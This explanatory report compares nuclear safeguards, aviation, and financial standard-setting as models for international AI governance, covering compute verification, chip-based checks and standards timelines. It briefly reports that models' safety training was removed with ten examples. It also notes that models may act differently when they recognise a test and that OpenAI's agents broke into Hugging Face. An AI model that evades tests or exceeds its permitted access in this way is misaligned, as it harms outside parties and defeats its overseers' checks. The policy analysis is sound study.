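Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 35 kg and measures 103 kg at the end. It should have 105 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. The gap could come from theft, plutonium stuck in the pipes or imprecise scales. A large plant that handled 8 tonnes a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of about 80 kg, so the agency also relies on cameras and seals.

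The agency judges how much material is too much by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The uncertainty at the imaginary plant therefore equals ten bombs' worth.

The 8 kg figure is partly a convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect roughly twice as often, so the number is contentious among the governments that pay for inspections.

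How often inspectors visit also depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Detection should take about as long as conversion, according to guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. In practice, the agency's timeliness goals are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A monthly check could therefore come about three weeks after a country had turned plutonium metal into bomb parts.

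Routine inspections cover declared sites. Since 1997 countries have also been able to sign a voluntary Additional Protocol, which requires them to report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit other places at short notice, often 24 hours, and take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of uranium. According to an undated IAEA summary from around 2021, 136 countries had a protocol in force.

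Inspectors report any breach to the agency's director general, who takes it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can act without proof that anyone built a bomb. Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that it can do so when the agency cannot verify that a country has *not* diverted nuclear material. Without that rule, a country could escape a finding by refusing to cooperate. The board asks the country to fix the breach and must report the case to the UN Security Council. If the country does nothing, the board can withdraw the agency's help (VCDNP, 2023). Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there.

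### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Carlson counts six countries that the board had found in breach by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Routine inspection on its own exposed few of them. Romania's new government disclosed what the old regime had done, and Libya gave up its programme in a deal with the United States and Britain. An exile group exposed secret Iranian sites in 2002, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, before inspectors had seen it. The list understates the agency's effect, though, because it leaves out any government that decided not to cheat for fear of inspectors.

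Iraq was a treaty member in good standing. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at the same centre that the inspectors did not visit. The world learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors everywhere. That failure led to the Additional Protocol.

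In North Korea the inspectors did catch the government lying. It said in 1992 that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 the agency asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the programme the following year but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then threw the inspectors out, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

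The current case is Iran, which the board reported to the Security Council in 2006. This led to UN sanctions, which were suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, this time over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the agency's inability to confirm that Iran's programme is peaceful is a matter for the Security Council (UK government, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

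Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since the strikes. The agency had calculated beforehand that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to check such material every month but has not seen it for almost a year and a half.

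The board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council, so Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action unlikely. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out diversion by Iran, but it did not find that any had occurred. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that the widespread impression was that the uranium was still near Isfahan. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

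Iran says that the strikes made safe access physically impossible, and its president has offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's complaint has some merit, even though Iran had failed for years to explain the uranium traces at its undeclared sites. A country deciding whether to show inspectors its data centres could reasonably ask whether the information would be used to choose targets for an attack.

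### The same steps for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the most developed attempt to apply the IAEA's design to AI. It proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety rules, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, and spread the benefits of AI. The agency would grow in stages out of the national AI safety institutes and the AI summits, adding on-site audits last. A separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would be the equivalent of the NPT. Only countries whose rules for frontier AI the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

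| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Help with nuclear energy in return for inspection | Chips, or access to models, in return for inspection | Something the leading countries want and do not already have |
| Declared sites and material | Declared data centres, chips and planned training runs | An international register |
| Material accounts | Chips made, sold, scrapped and still in place | Records for chips already sold |
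| 8 kg of plutonium | A level of training compute, such as 10^26 operations | Agreement on how compute relates to danger |
| Detection within a month to a year | Detection before a training run ends | Continuous monitoring |
| Routine inspections | Audits of data centres | Any country's consent |
| Additional Protocol | Searches for undeclared clusters | A signature as telling as a trace of uranium |
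| Report to the Security Council | The same, or a cut in chip supplies | A penalty that the United States and China could not block |

The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, are both exempt from the treaty's mandatory inspections. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would send inspectors to Brazil and Japan, where nobody is training the most capable models, and let American and Chinese laboratories choose what to open to inspection. A useful AI agency would have to begin with the countries that the IAEA leaves largely alone. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because each side inspected the other.

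Chips would give an AI agency one advantage over the nuclear agency. Belfield notes that each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A supplier could therefore hurt most countries by refusing to sell to them, but this would hurt China less as its own chip industry grows.

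### How many chips does a run of 10^26 operations need?

When Belfield wrote in 2024, 10^26 operations was larger than any training run yet carried out, and it had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny in proposed and actual rules. The number of chips behind such a run is easy to estimate:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. The Blackwell chips that followed can do about 2.5 × 10^15. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we can assume they achieve 40% of the peak. Including servers and cooling, each H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts and each Blackwell chip roughly 2 kilowatts.

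| Chip | Operations per chip in 100 days | Chips needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.5 × 10^21 | about 29,000 | about 43 megawatts |
| Blackwell | 8.6 × 10^21 | about 11,600 | about 23 megawatts |

If the chips achieved only 30% of their peak, the run would need a third more of them.

Inspectors could find 11,600 chips if the owner had registered them, and buying that many from one of very few suppliers would leave a trail of invoices. A hidden cluster would be much harder to find. A data centre drawing 23 megawatts is an ordinary industrial customer, and satellite images can show its cooling equipment but not whether the chips inside are training a model or serving video. Future frontier training runs would be far more conspicuous. Belfield projects that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts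 of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

The owner can also change how long a run takes by using more or fewer chips. About 46,000 Blackwell chips would finish the same run in 25 days, so an inspector who visits monthly could miss it. With 2,900 chips, the run would take 400 days, and each month of it would look like a modest research project.

Smuggling can supply enough chips for a hidden training run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If all were H100s, they could do 10^26 operations in about a year and a half.

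Accounting for chips would have the same problem as accounting for plutonium. A country with a million Blackwell chips that lost track of 1.2% of them would be missing enough for a 100-day training run. Chips are easier to count than a liquid in a pipe, since each one could carry a serial number, but they give off no radiation, so a stray one is harder to detect.

### Checking chips, data centres and electricity

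The proposals for verification differ mainly in how much access they require. Customs records, electricity bills, satellite images and whistleblowers require no access from the developer. They could point an agency towards a suspicious building, as satellite images did in North Korea, but none of them shows what the chips are computing. Electricity bills are a better clue to gigawatt sites than to a cluster of the size just calculated.

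Belfield next proposes usage reports from the largest data centres. Under one scheme, an auditor would send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and look for signs of tampering. The scheme covers only chips the auditor knows about, so it needs a complete register before it can catch deliberate cheats.

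More ambitious designs would build the check into the chip. FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", would add a small security processor inside a tamper-proof casing. The chip could then prove a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train" without revealing the model, and a group of countries could jointly decide what rules the chips enforced. Gomes suggests starting with three:

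- chips keep a signed record of every training run above a threshold
- the most capable models run only on approved hardware, so that nobody can quietly make a second copy
- chips check in regularly, and lose some of their capability if they miss the date

Chips that are kept offline, in a military installation for example, could carry a license that expires unless somebody renews it.

None of this exists at the scale an agency would need. FlexHEG is a proposal, and its designers expect early versions to sacrifice some security or sophistication. Most of the secure hardware on sale today protects ordinary processors, which run only small AI models well. In tests that Gomes cites, graphics chips were on average about 12 times faster. The chips already in data centres will keep running for years without any built-in check. Gomes replies that the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals allowed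 a similar transition. The comparison is a little generous, because a stockpile of old chips might give its owner an advantage over rivals, which old refrigerators did not.

No country has yet let an international team audit a frontier data centre. A trial between friendly governments would be cheap and answer basic questions, such as whether inspectors can count chips reliably without seeing trade secrets.

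### After the weights are out

Even if an AI agency knew about every large training run, it could not account for the resulting models the way the nuclear agency accounts for uranium. If a thief takes 8 kg of uranium, the accounts show that 8 kg is missing. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer can copy as often as it likes, so a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place.

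Developers also publish weights deliberately. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them adapted from others, and people can run compressed versions on home computers. Gomes argues that no single country can contain this, since a model that one government restricts will remain available somewhere else. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after finding that it is dangerous. Built-in safeguards offer little protection, because researchers have removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to an open model and, through the developer's own customization service, to a closed one, though a closed developer can withdraw the service.

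Gomes proposes controlling the hardware that runs the models. This could work for the largest models, which need data-centre chips. It does little about smaller models running on old machines, and models of a given ability keep getting smaller and cheaper to run. Export controls on chips have the same limitation, because they can delay the training of a model but cannot recall one that is already public.

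An agency would need to see an open-weight model's test results before the model is released, and somebody would need the power to block the release. The IAEA has no equivalent power over what a country does with its declared material for peaceful purposes. People who worry mainly about open-weight models are therefore asking for an international licensing authority, and the IAEA is a poor precedent for one.

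### Other differences, and how much they matter

Private ownership of the AI industry is less of an obstacle to inspection than critics suggest. Private companies own nuclear plants in several countries, and the IAEA deals with them through governments, which oblige the companies to cooperate. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. AI companies would still have more to lose, because a leaked weight file gives a rival the entire product. Inspectors who could confirm a training run's size without access to the weights would remove most of that worry, which is a good reason to fund the cryptographic methods for doing this before anyone negotiates a treaty.

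The lack of an agreed danger threshold is more serious. Several works in Hatz's review contrast today's arguments about AI with 1945, when Hiroshima had shown what a bomb could do. Belfield answered in 2024 that governments already agreed on much of the risk and that testing would supply evidence for the rest. Testing can show whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but it does not make 10^26 operations a fixed boundary between safe and dangerous models. The significant quantity is also a rough number, as the gap between 4 kg and 8 kg shows, but plutonium does not become more potent over time. The IAEA has used the same figures for enriched uranium since at least 1980, whereas better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute every year. An AI agency would have to revise its threshold constantly, and each revision would change who had to admit inspectors.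 Belfield acknowledges that the scheme loses much of its appeal if progress stops depending on ever larger training runs, or if developers learn to spread a run over many sites.

A country or company may also gain more by cheating on AI rules than on nuclear ones. A country that breaks the NPT spends years getting a weapon that others already have, and probably faces sanctions. A company or country that secretly trained a much better model might get a system that speeds up its own research and so widens its lead. It could have that system within 100 days, which is less time than the nuclear agency's board usually takes to make a decision about Iran. The main answer in the literature is deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal in Hatz's review, rival powers would threaten to sabotage any data centre that seemed about to produce a dominant system. They would need good information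 about what their rivals are doing, which is an argument for inspection, but the threat of sabotage would also make each side more reluctant to reveal where its chips are.

Hatz's conclusion is more favorable to the nuclear analogy than most of the works under review. Hatz argues that even where the IAEA is a poor model, nuclear history provides terms for thinking about deterrence, shows which approaches fail, and makes bold proposals respectable to discuss. This is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but a government deciding whether to fund an agency needs to know whether the agency would work. On that question, the review reports that most authors doubt that anyone should copy a single institution, and several would combine parts of the IAEA with parts of other bodies.

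A more hopeful study in the review argued in 2023 that checking AI agreements could become about as hard as checking nuclear ones, which countries have managed, if countries focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. When Gomes surveyed the hardware in April 2026, chips with such checks built in were still unavailable for most uses.

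## How does civil aviation set worldwide rules, and could AI copy the method?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety rules for 193 countries. National governments license pilots, aircraft and airlines, and ICAO audits how well they do it. If a government neglects this job, other countries may restrict its airlines. This model is more promising for AI than the nuclear one because it needs no international inspectors inside companies. But it depends on countries wanting access to each other's markets, and the United States and China have already cut off much of their AI trade with each other.

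### The Chicago Convention

Fifty-two countries signed ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention, in December 1944, and it took effect in April 1947. Its first article recognises that every country has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so an airline can fly abroad only on terms the other country accepts.

An aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness and crew licenses from the country where it is registered. Article 33, in the 1944 text reproduced by the Philippine Judiciary E-Library, requires other countries to accept those papers if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. This conditional mutual recognition spares each country from testing every foreign aircraft itself and gives it lawful grounds to turn away aircraft from countries with lax rules.

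ICAO now manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) in 19 annexes to the convention. A standard applies to every member that has not declared an exception, while a recommended practice is advice.

### From a missing airliner to a rule

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board, and nobody knew where in the ocean it had crashed. ICAO responded by requiring airlines to track their large aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the oceans.

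A proposal for a new rule can come from ICAO's staff, a member country or an international organisation, according to IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, a guide by the air traffic controllers' federation. Accident investigations regularly lead to proposals. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 technical experts, decides whether to take up the work and normally hands it to a panel of specialists from governments and industry. The Commission then reviews the panel's draft, sends it to countries and industry for comment, revises it, and passes it to the Council with an assessment of its likely impact, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*.

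The Council consists of 36 countries elected by the full membership. Adopting a standard requires two-thirds of them, or 24 votes, and typically takes about two years. The Council adopted the tracking rule in November 2015. Once a standard is adopted, ICAO sends it to all its members, and it takes effect unless a majority of them, currently 97, register disapproval. A country that does nothing is therefore covered by the new rule, whereas under an ordinary treaty it would be covered only if it agreed.

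The rule still has no effect on an airline until a government puts it into national law. The European Union, for example, wrote a tracking duty into its own regulations, and an airline that ignored it would have to answer to its national regulator. A government may also depart from the standard, but Article 38 then requires it to notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has amended an existing standard. ICAO must tell every other member. If a country required tracking only for aircraft above 60 tonnes, instead of the standard's 45.5 tonnes, the other members would be told. An aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard must have the failings listed on its certificate, and it then needs permission from each country it enters.

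The duty to notify covers standards but not recommended practices, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* notes, and countries often neglect it. ICAO has called the reporting "not entirely satisfactory". Even so, the duty would be easy to add to OpenAI's plan of September 2026, which lets each government decide whether to adopt the standards. Governments would keep that freedom but would have to say publicly which standards they had rejected.

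### Ratings and refusals

ICAO audits a country's aviation laws, inspector training, licensing and surveillance of airlines, and publishes the results, but it cannot fine anyone. The convention lets ICAO's Council settle disputes between members, but the Council did not decide one on its merits until May 2025, when it found Russia in breach over the destruction of flight MH17 above Ukraine in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, and an appeal suspends such a decision until the court rules.

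Pressure on governments to meet ICAO's standards comes mostly from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the rating covers a country's ability to meet those standards, not the safety of individual airlines. Category 1 means the country meets them. Airlines from a Category 2 country can generally keep their existing US services but cannot add any, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported in Costa Rica's case.

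The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 in 2015. *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights* (The Nation Thailand) traces the decision to gaps in Thai law and a shortage of inspectors qualified on the aircraft that Thai airlines flew, problems that ICAO had also raised. Thailand resolved ICAO's most serious concern in 2017 but regained its Category 1 rating only in April 2025, according to *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025).

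The American penalty hurt Thailand less than it might have because, according to ch-aviation, Thai Airways had given up its loss-making flights to the United States shortly before the downgrade. But other governments, including South Korea's, also refer to the FAA's ratings, so a poor rating can hurt a country's airlines on routes that don't involve the United States.

According to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), 90% of rated countries now meet ICAO's standards, which the agency presents as evidence that the ratings work. The ratings probably do help, but they have the least effect on countries whose airlines don't want to fly to the United States, and the 90% figure leaves those countries out.

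Refusing entry to aircraft also fails when enough countries still let them land. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia re-registered hundreds of aircraft that its airlines had leased from abroad. The Flight Safety Foundation (2023) found it most concerning that these aircraft were still landing at airports outside Russia and Belarus, and reminded the receiving countries of their duty to check that the aircraft met ICAO's standards.

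### How the 737 MAX broke trust in American certificates

When countries accept each other's certificates, one regulator's mistake can spread to all of them. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with an American certificate that other regulators had accepted after limited checks of their own. The American regulator, the FAA, had left much of the detailed work to Boeing employees.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. An early safety analysis assumed MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, but the version Boeing delivered could move it by 2.5 degrees, and do so repeatedly. The pilots' manuals did not describe it. After faulty sensor readings, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX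 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

China's regulator told its airlines to stop flying the MAX the day after the second crash. That same day the FAA told foreign regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. Britain, the European Union and many others closed their airspace to it over the next two days, and the United States grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had.

Other regulators no longer relied on the FAA's judgment alone. The FAA cleared a repaired MAX in November 2020, but Europe's regulator carried out its own review and test flights before following in January 2021, and China's waited until December 2021. The FAA had also invited nine other authorities, including China's, to join a review of the original certification. The review found that information about MCAS had reached FAA staff in fragments, so nobody there could judge the system as a whole.

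An ICAO audit would not have caught the fault, because auditors examine a country's laws, staff and procedures, not individual designs. Several other regulators had engineers who could form their own view, and every country had kept the right to close its airspace, which limited the damage. An agreement between countries to accept each other's AI tests would need the same protections. If America's CAISI relied on a developer's own test results, and 20 other governments relied on CAISI, 21 approvals would depend on one company having tested its model properly.

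### Certifying countries instead of AI companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for applying the aviation method to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies or models. Its assessors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. National regulators would normally inspect the companies, which should make governments less afraid that foreign inspectors will take trade secrets.

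In one version of the scheme, a certified country would have to license three things:

- any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 operations
- the companies that train such models
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

The data centres would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and turn away unlicensed ones. Trager and colleagues expected the thresholds to change over time, and they would have to. At the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 116 of them would reach the threshold of 10^24 operations in 100 days. A data centre with 900 chips, too small to need a license, could train a model with almost eight times that many operations in that time.

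Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or that used such AI anywhere in their supply chain. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified countries. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, from a strong one, in which a country must write them into its own law before it can be certified.

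Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes effort that each government would prefer to leave to others. The strong version addresses this by making the bans law in advance, so the punishment happens unless governments organise to stop it. A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which the proposal cites, supports the emphasis on trade. It found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement is fragile, because the departure of one or two large markets could lead the others to drop the bans.

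Countries too small to run an AI regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies for them. Trager and colleagues suggest this might also be more credible, quoting Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Blix compared his inspectors to those of an elevator company, since a sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the elevator would reassure nobody.

The scheme would not need a treaty. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of their scheme, suggests that a few major players could start it and let the trade rules bring in the rest.

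The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, already works much like this. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their systems and a "black list" of those with the most serious weaknesses. In a June 2026 text, which the Government of Bermuda (2026) passed on to its financial firms, FATF calls on all countries to apply extra checks to dealings with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, counter-measures. In some ways FATF is a better precedent for AI than ICAO. Money, like software, can cross borders without passing through a checkpoint such as an airport, and governments control it mainly by making banks check their customers. For AI, cloud providers and app stores could do this checking.

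### A country that fails

Suppose a mid-sized country hosts several data centres and one company that trains models above the threshold. The company earns $2 billion a year, $1.4 billion of it abroad. The IAIO's assessors find that the country's licensing law follows the international text almost word for word. But the regulator employs six engineers, has never refused an application, and cannot check how much compute a training run has used. One data centre has rented 5,000 chips to a customer whose identity nobody recorded.

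The IAIO gives the country a year to fix this. The country does too little, so the IAIO withdraws its certificate. Other governments then apply their own laws. If these resembled the FAA's Category 2, the company could keep its foreign customers but not sign new ones. An airline in a mature market might tolerate that for years, as Thai airlines did, but an AI company whose foreign sales were about to double would lose $1.4 billion in the first year. The country's data centres could not buy new chips either. Its government would have strong reason to hire inspectors or borrow the IAIO's.

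A full import ban would be much harder to apply. A software firm in a certified country that had built the company's model into an accounting program would have to replace the model and prove that it had done so. A customs officer cannot see which model a program uses. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export-control methods would have to develop further. If the company had published its model's weights, people could keep using the model even after a ban stopped its sale.

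The case also assumes that the country needs the certified markets more than they need it. A country that made its own chips and had a large home market could ignore the verdict and trade with other uncertified countries.

### Bank rules without a treaty

Altman's July 2026 proposal for an American-led forum also cited international financial standards. OpenAI's September plan, under which each country decides for itself, is closer to those standards than to aviation's rules.

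The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors. The central banks of the leading economies set it up in 1974 after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses in other countries. Its best-known rule, from 1988, requires banks to fund at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, with capital that can absorb losses. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, but members promise to put them into national law. They also review one another and publish grades. More than 100 countries adopted the 1988 rule, far more than have ever sat on the Committee.

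The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis, to coordinate finance ministries, central banks and bodies like the Basel Committee. Every year the FSB lists about 30 banks whose collapse could damage the world economy, and these banks must hold extra capital. A similar list of frontier AI developers would suit OpenAI's wish to limit the heaviest requirements to a few rich laboratories.

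| Body | Who applies its rules | How it checks | What a country risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | National aviation authorities | Its own audits | Limits on its airlines abroad |
| FATF | Governments and banks | Reviews by other members | Extra checks on its payments |
| Basel Committee | National bank supervisors | Reviews by other members | A poor grade, and obstacles for its banks abroad |
| FSB | Finance ministries and supervisors | Reviews by other members | Mainly embarrassment |
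| IAIO (proposed) | National AI regulators | Assessment of each country | Loss of trade in AI and chips |

Large members have delayed financial standards they found inconvenient. The Basel Committee agreed the last part of its post-crisis rules in 2017, to take effect in January 2022, and its oversight body postponed the start to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The United States, the European Union and Britain all missed even the later date, partly because their banks lobbied against the change and none of them wanted to move before the others. AI companies could also argue against being bound by rules before their competitors abroad.

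### Does AI have what aviation had?

Aircraft engineers shared much of the knowledge they needed when they wrote the first standards. They could load a wing until it broke and compare the result with the forces it would meet in flight. No comparable test exists for a frontier model, which may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Much of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Trager and colleagues point out that even a sensible compute threshold depends on how efficient the newest training methods are, which developers do not like to reveal. A government could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other governments would have less reason to believe it. Some standards avoid this problem. For example, a test of whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack may need few industrial secrets.

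Aviation accidents are hard to hide, and Article 26 of the convention requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to open an inquiry if people have died or the crash points to a serious technical defect. It must let the country where the aircraft is registered send observers, and must share the report. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists accident reports among the sources of new standards. An AI failure, by contrast, may leave only logs that the company holds. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was a victim outside the company. If they had only escaped onto OpenAI's own servers, outsiders would have depended on the company to tell them.

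Article 26 looks like the easiest part of the system to copy for AI. The country where the harm occurred would investigate, and the developer's home country would send observers and receive the findings. Two or three governments could agree to this without founding an organisation, but the developer's government would have to make the company hand over its logs.

AI companies also want to operate abroad, and certificates can help them win foreign customers. Private auditors already certify companies under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and a 2025 standard sets requirements for those auditors, according to the think tank CEPA. Because the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company, it resembles an airline's operating license more than an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends adding a certificate for the AI product itself and extending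 to AI the international networks through which countries accept each other's accredited auditors.

This motive is weak between the two leading AI powers, though. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and the United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips there, so a threat to cut off trade would add little. But American and Chinese companies compete for customers in Europe, India, Brazil and South-East Asia. If those markets required the same certificate from both, each side would have a commercial reason to meet the standard, whatever it thought of the other. The United Nations University similarly suggests making transparency a condition of market access. Open-weight models would weaken this incentive, since people can use them without buying anything from the developer.

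The great powers also had few reasons to distrust aviation's rules. Trager and colleagues contrast this with AI, where a government might use an international monitor to learn what a rival's laboratories can do. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, which are usually easy to tell from military ones. The IAIO would likewise leave out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence work, but the same model can have both civilian and military uses. A government could remove its most capable model from the scheme by moving the project into its defence ministry.

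## Can standards be written fast enough for AI, and does moving first decide them?

Formal standards bodies usually take 18 months to four years to write a rule, while the abilities of frontier models can change enormously in less than a year. ICAO typically needs about two years, which suits an industry that flies the same aircraft designs for decades. Faster methods exist, but each gives fewer people a say or produces a text that fewer people have checked. Speed may also matter because whoever writes the early rules could decide what everyone else has to follow.

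### The stages of an ISO standard

SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, has to follow the two organisations' common procedure. ISO/IEC (2026) gives the current version, which has these stages after an optional preliminary one:

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the national members voting must agree to start, and in a large committee at least five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
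| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No fixed time |
| Committee | National members comment until the chair judges that they agree | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national members of ISO and IEC vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | They vote again, without changing the text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central offices correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

The default votes and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. The procedure also allows up to 54 weeks in total between stages for compiling comments, preparing texts and sending them out, so a standard could take 21 months even if drafting took only a day. Committees can skip the committee stage when their experts already agree, and the approval vote when the enquiry succeeds and the text needs no technical changes.

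Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, so members don't have to be unanimous. An objector has a right to a hearing but no veto. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which includes interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, gives 18, 24 or 36 months as the time an ISO standard takes. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI companies, took about 40 months. Work on it began in August 2020, according to the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, and SC 42 published it on 18 December 2023. SC 42 had a draft on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People in Britain could comment until 2 January 2023, so they had about a month to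 consider what ChatGPT might change.

Some of the delay comes from efforts to include more people. Roberts and Ziosi heard that newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. One interviewee thought it took more than 18 months, the length of ISO's shortest timetable, to become comfortable with the process.

### Europe's missed deadlines

The EU made its AI Act depend on standards that nobody had written yet. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. They missed the April 2025 deadline and another in August 2025,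 according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AI standards group AIQI Consortium, blamed the complexity of the work, a shortage of resources and a very large and diverse committee. The Act also contains requirements that no international standard covered. In another article, Smith described heated arguments among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

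In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The two organisations would also skip the final vote on any draft that did well in the public enquiry and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

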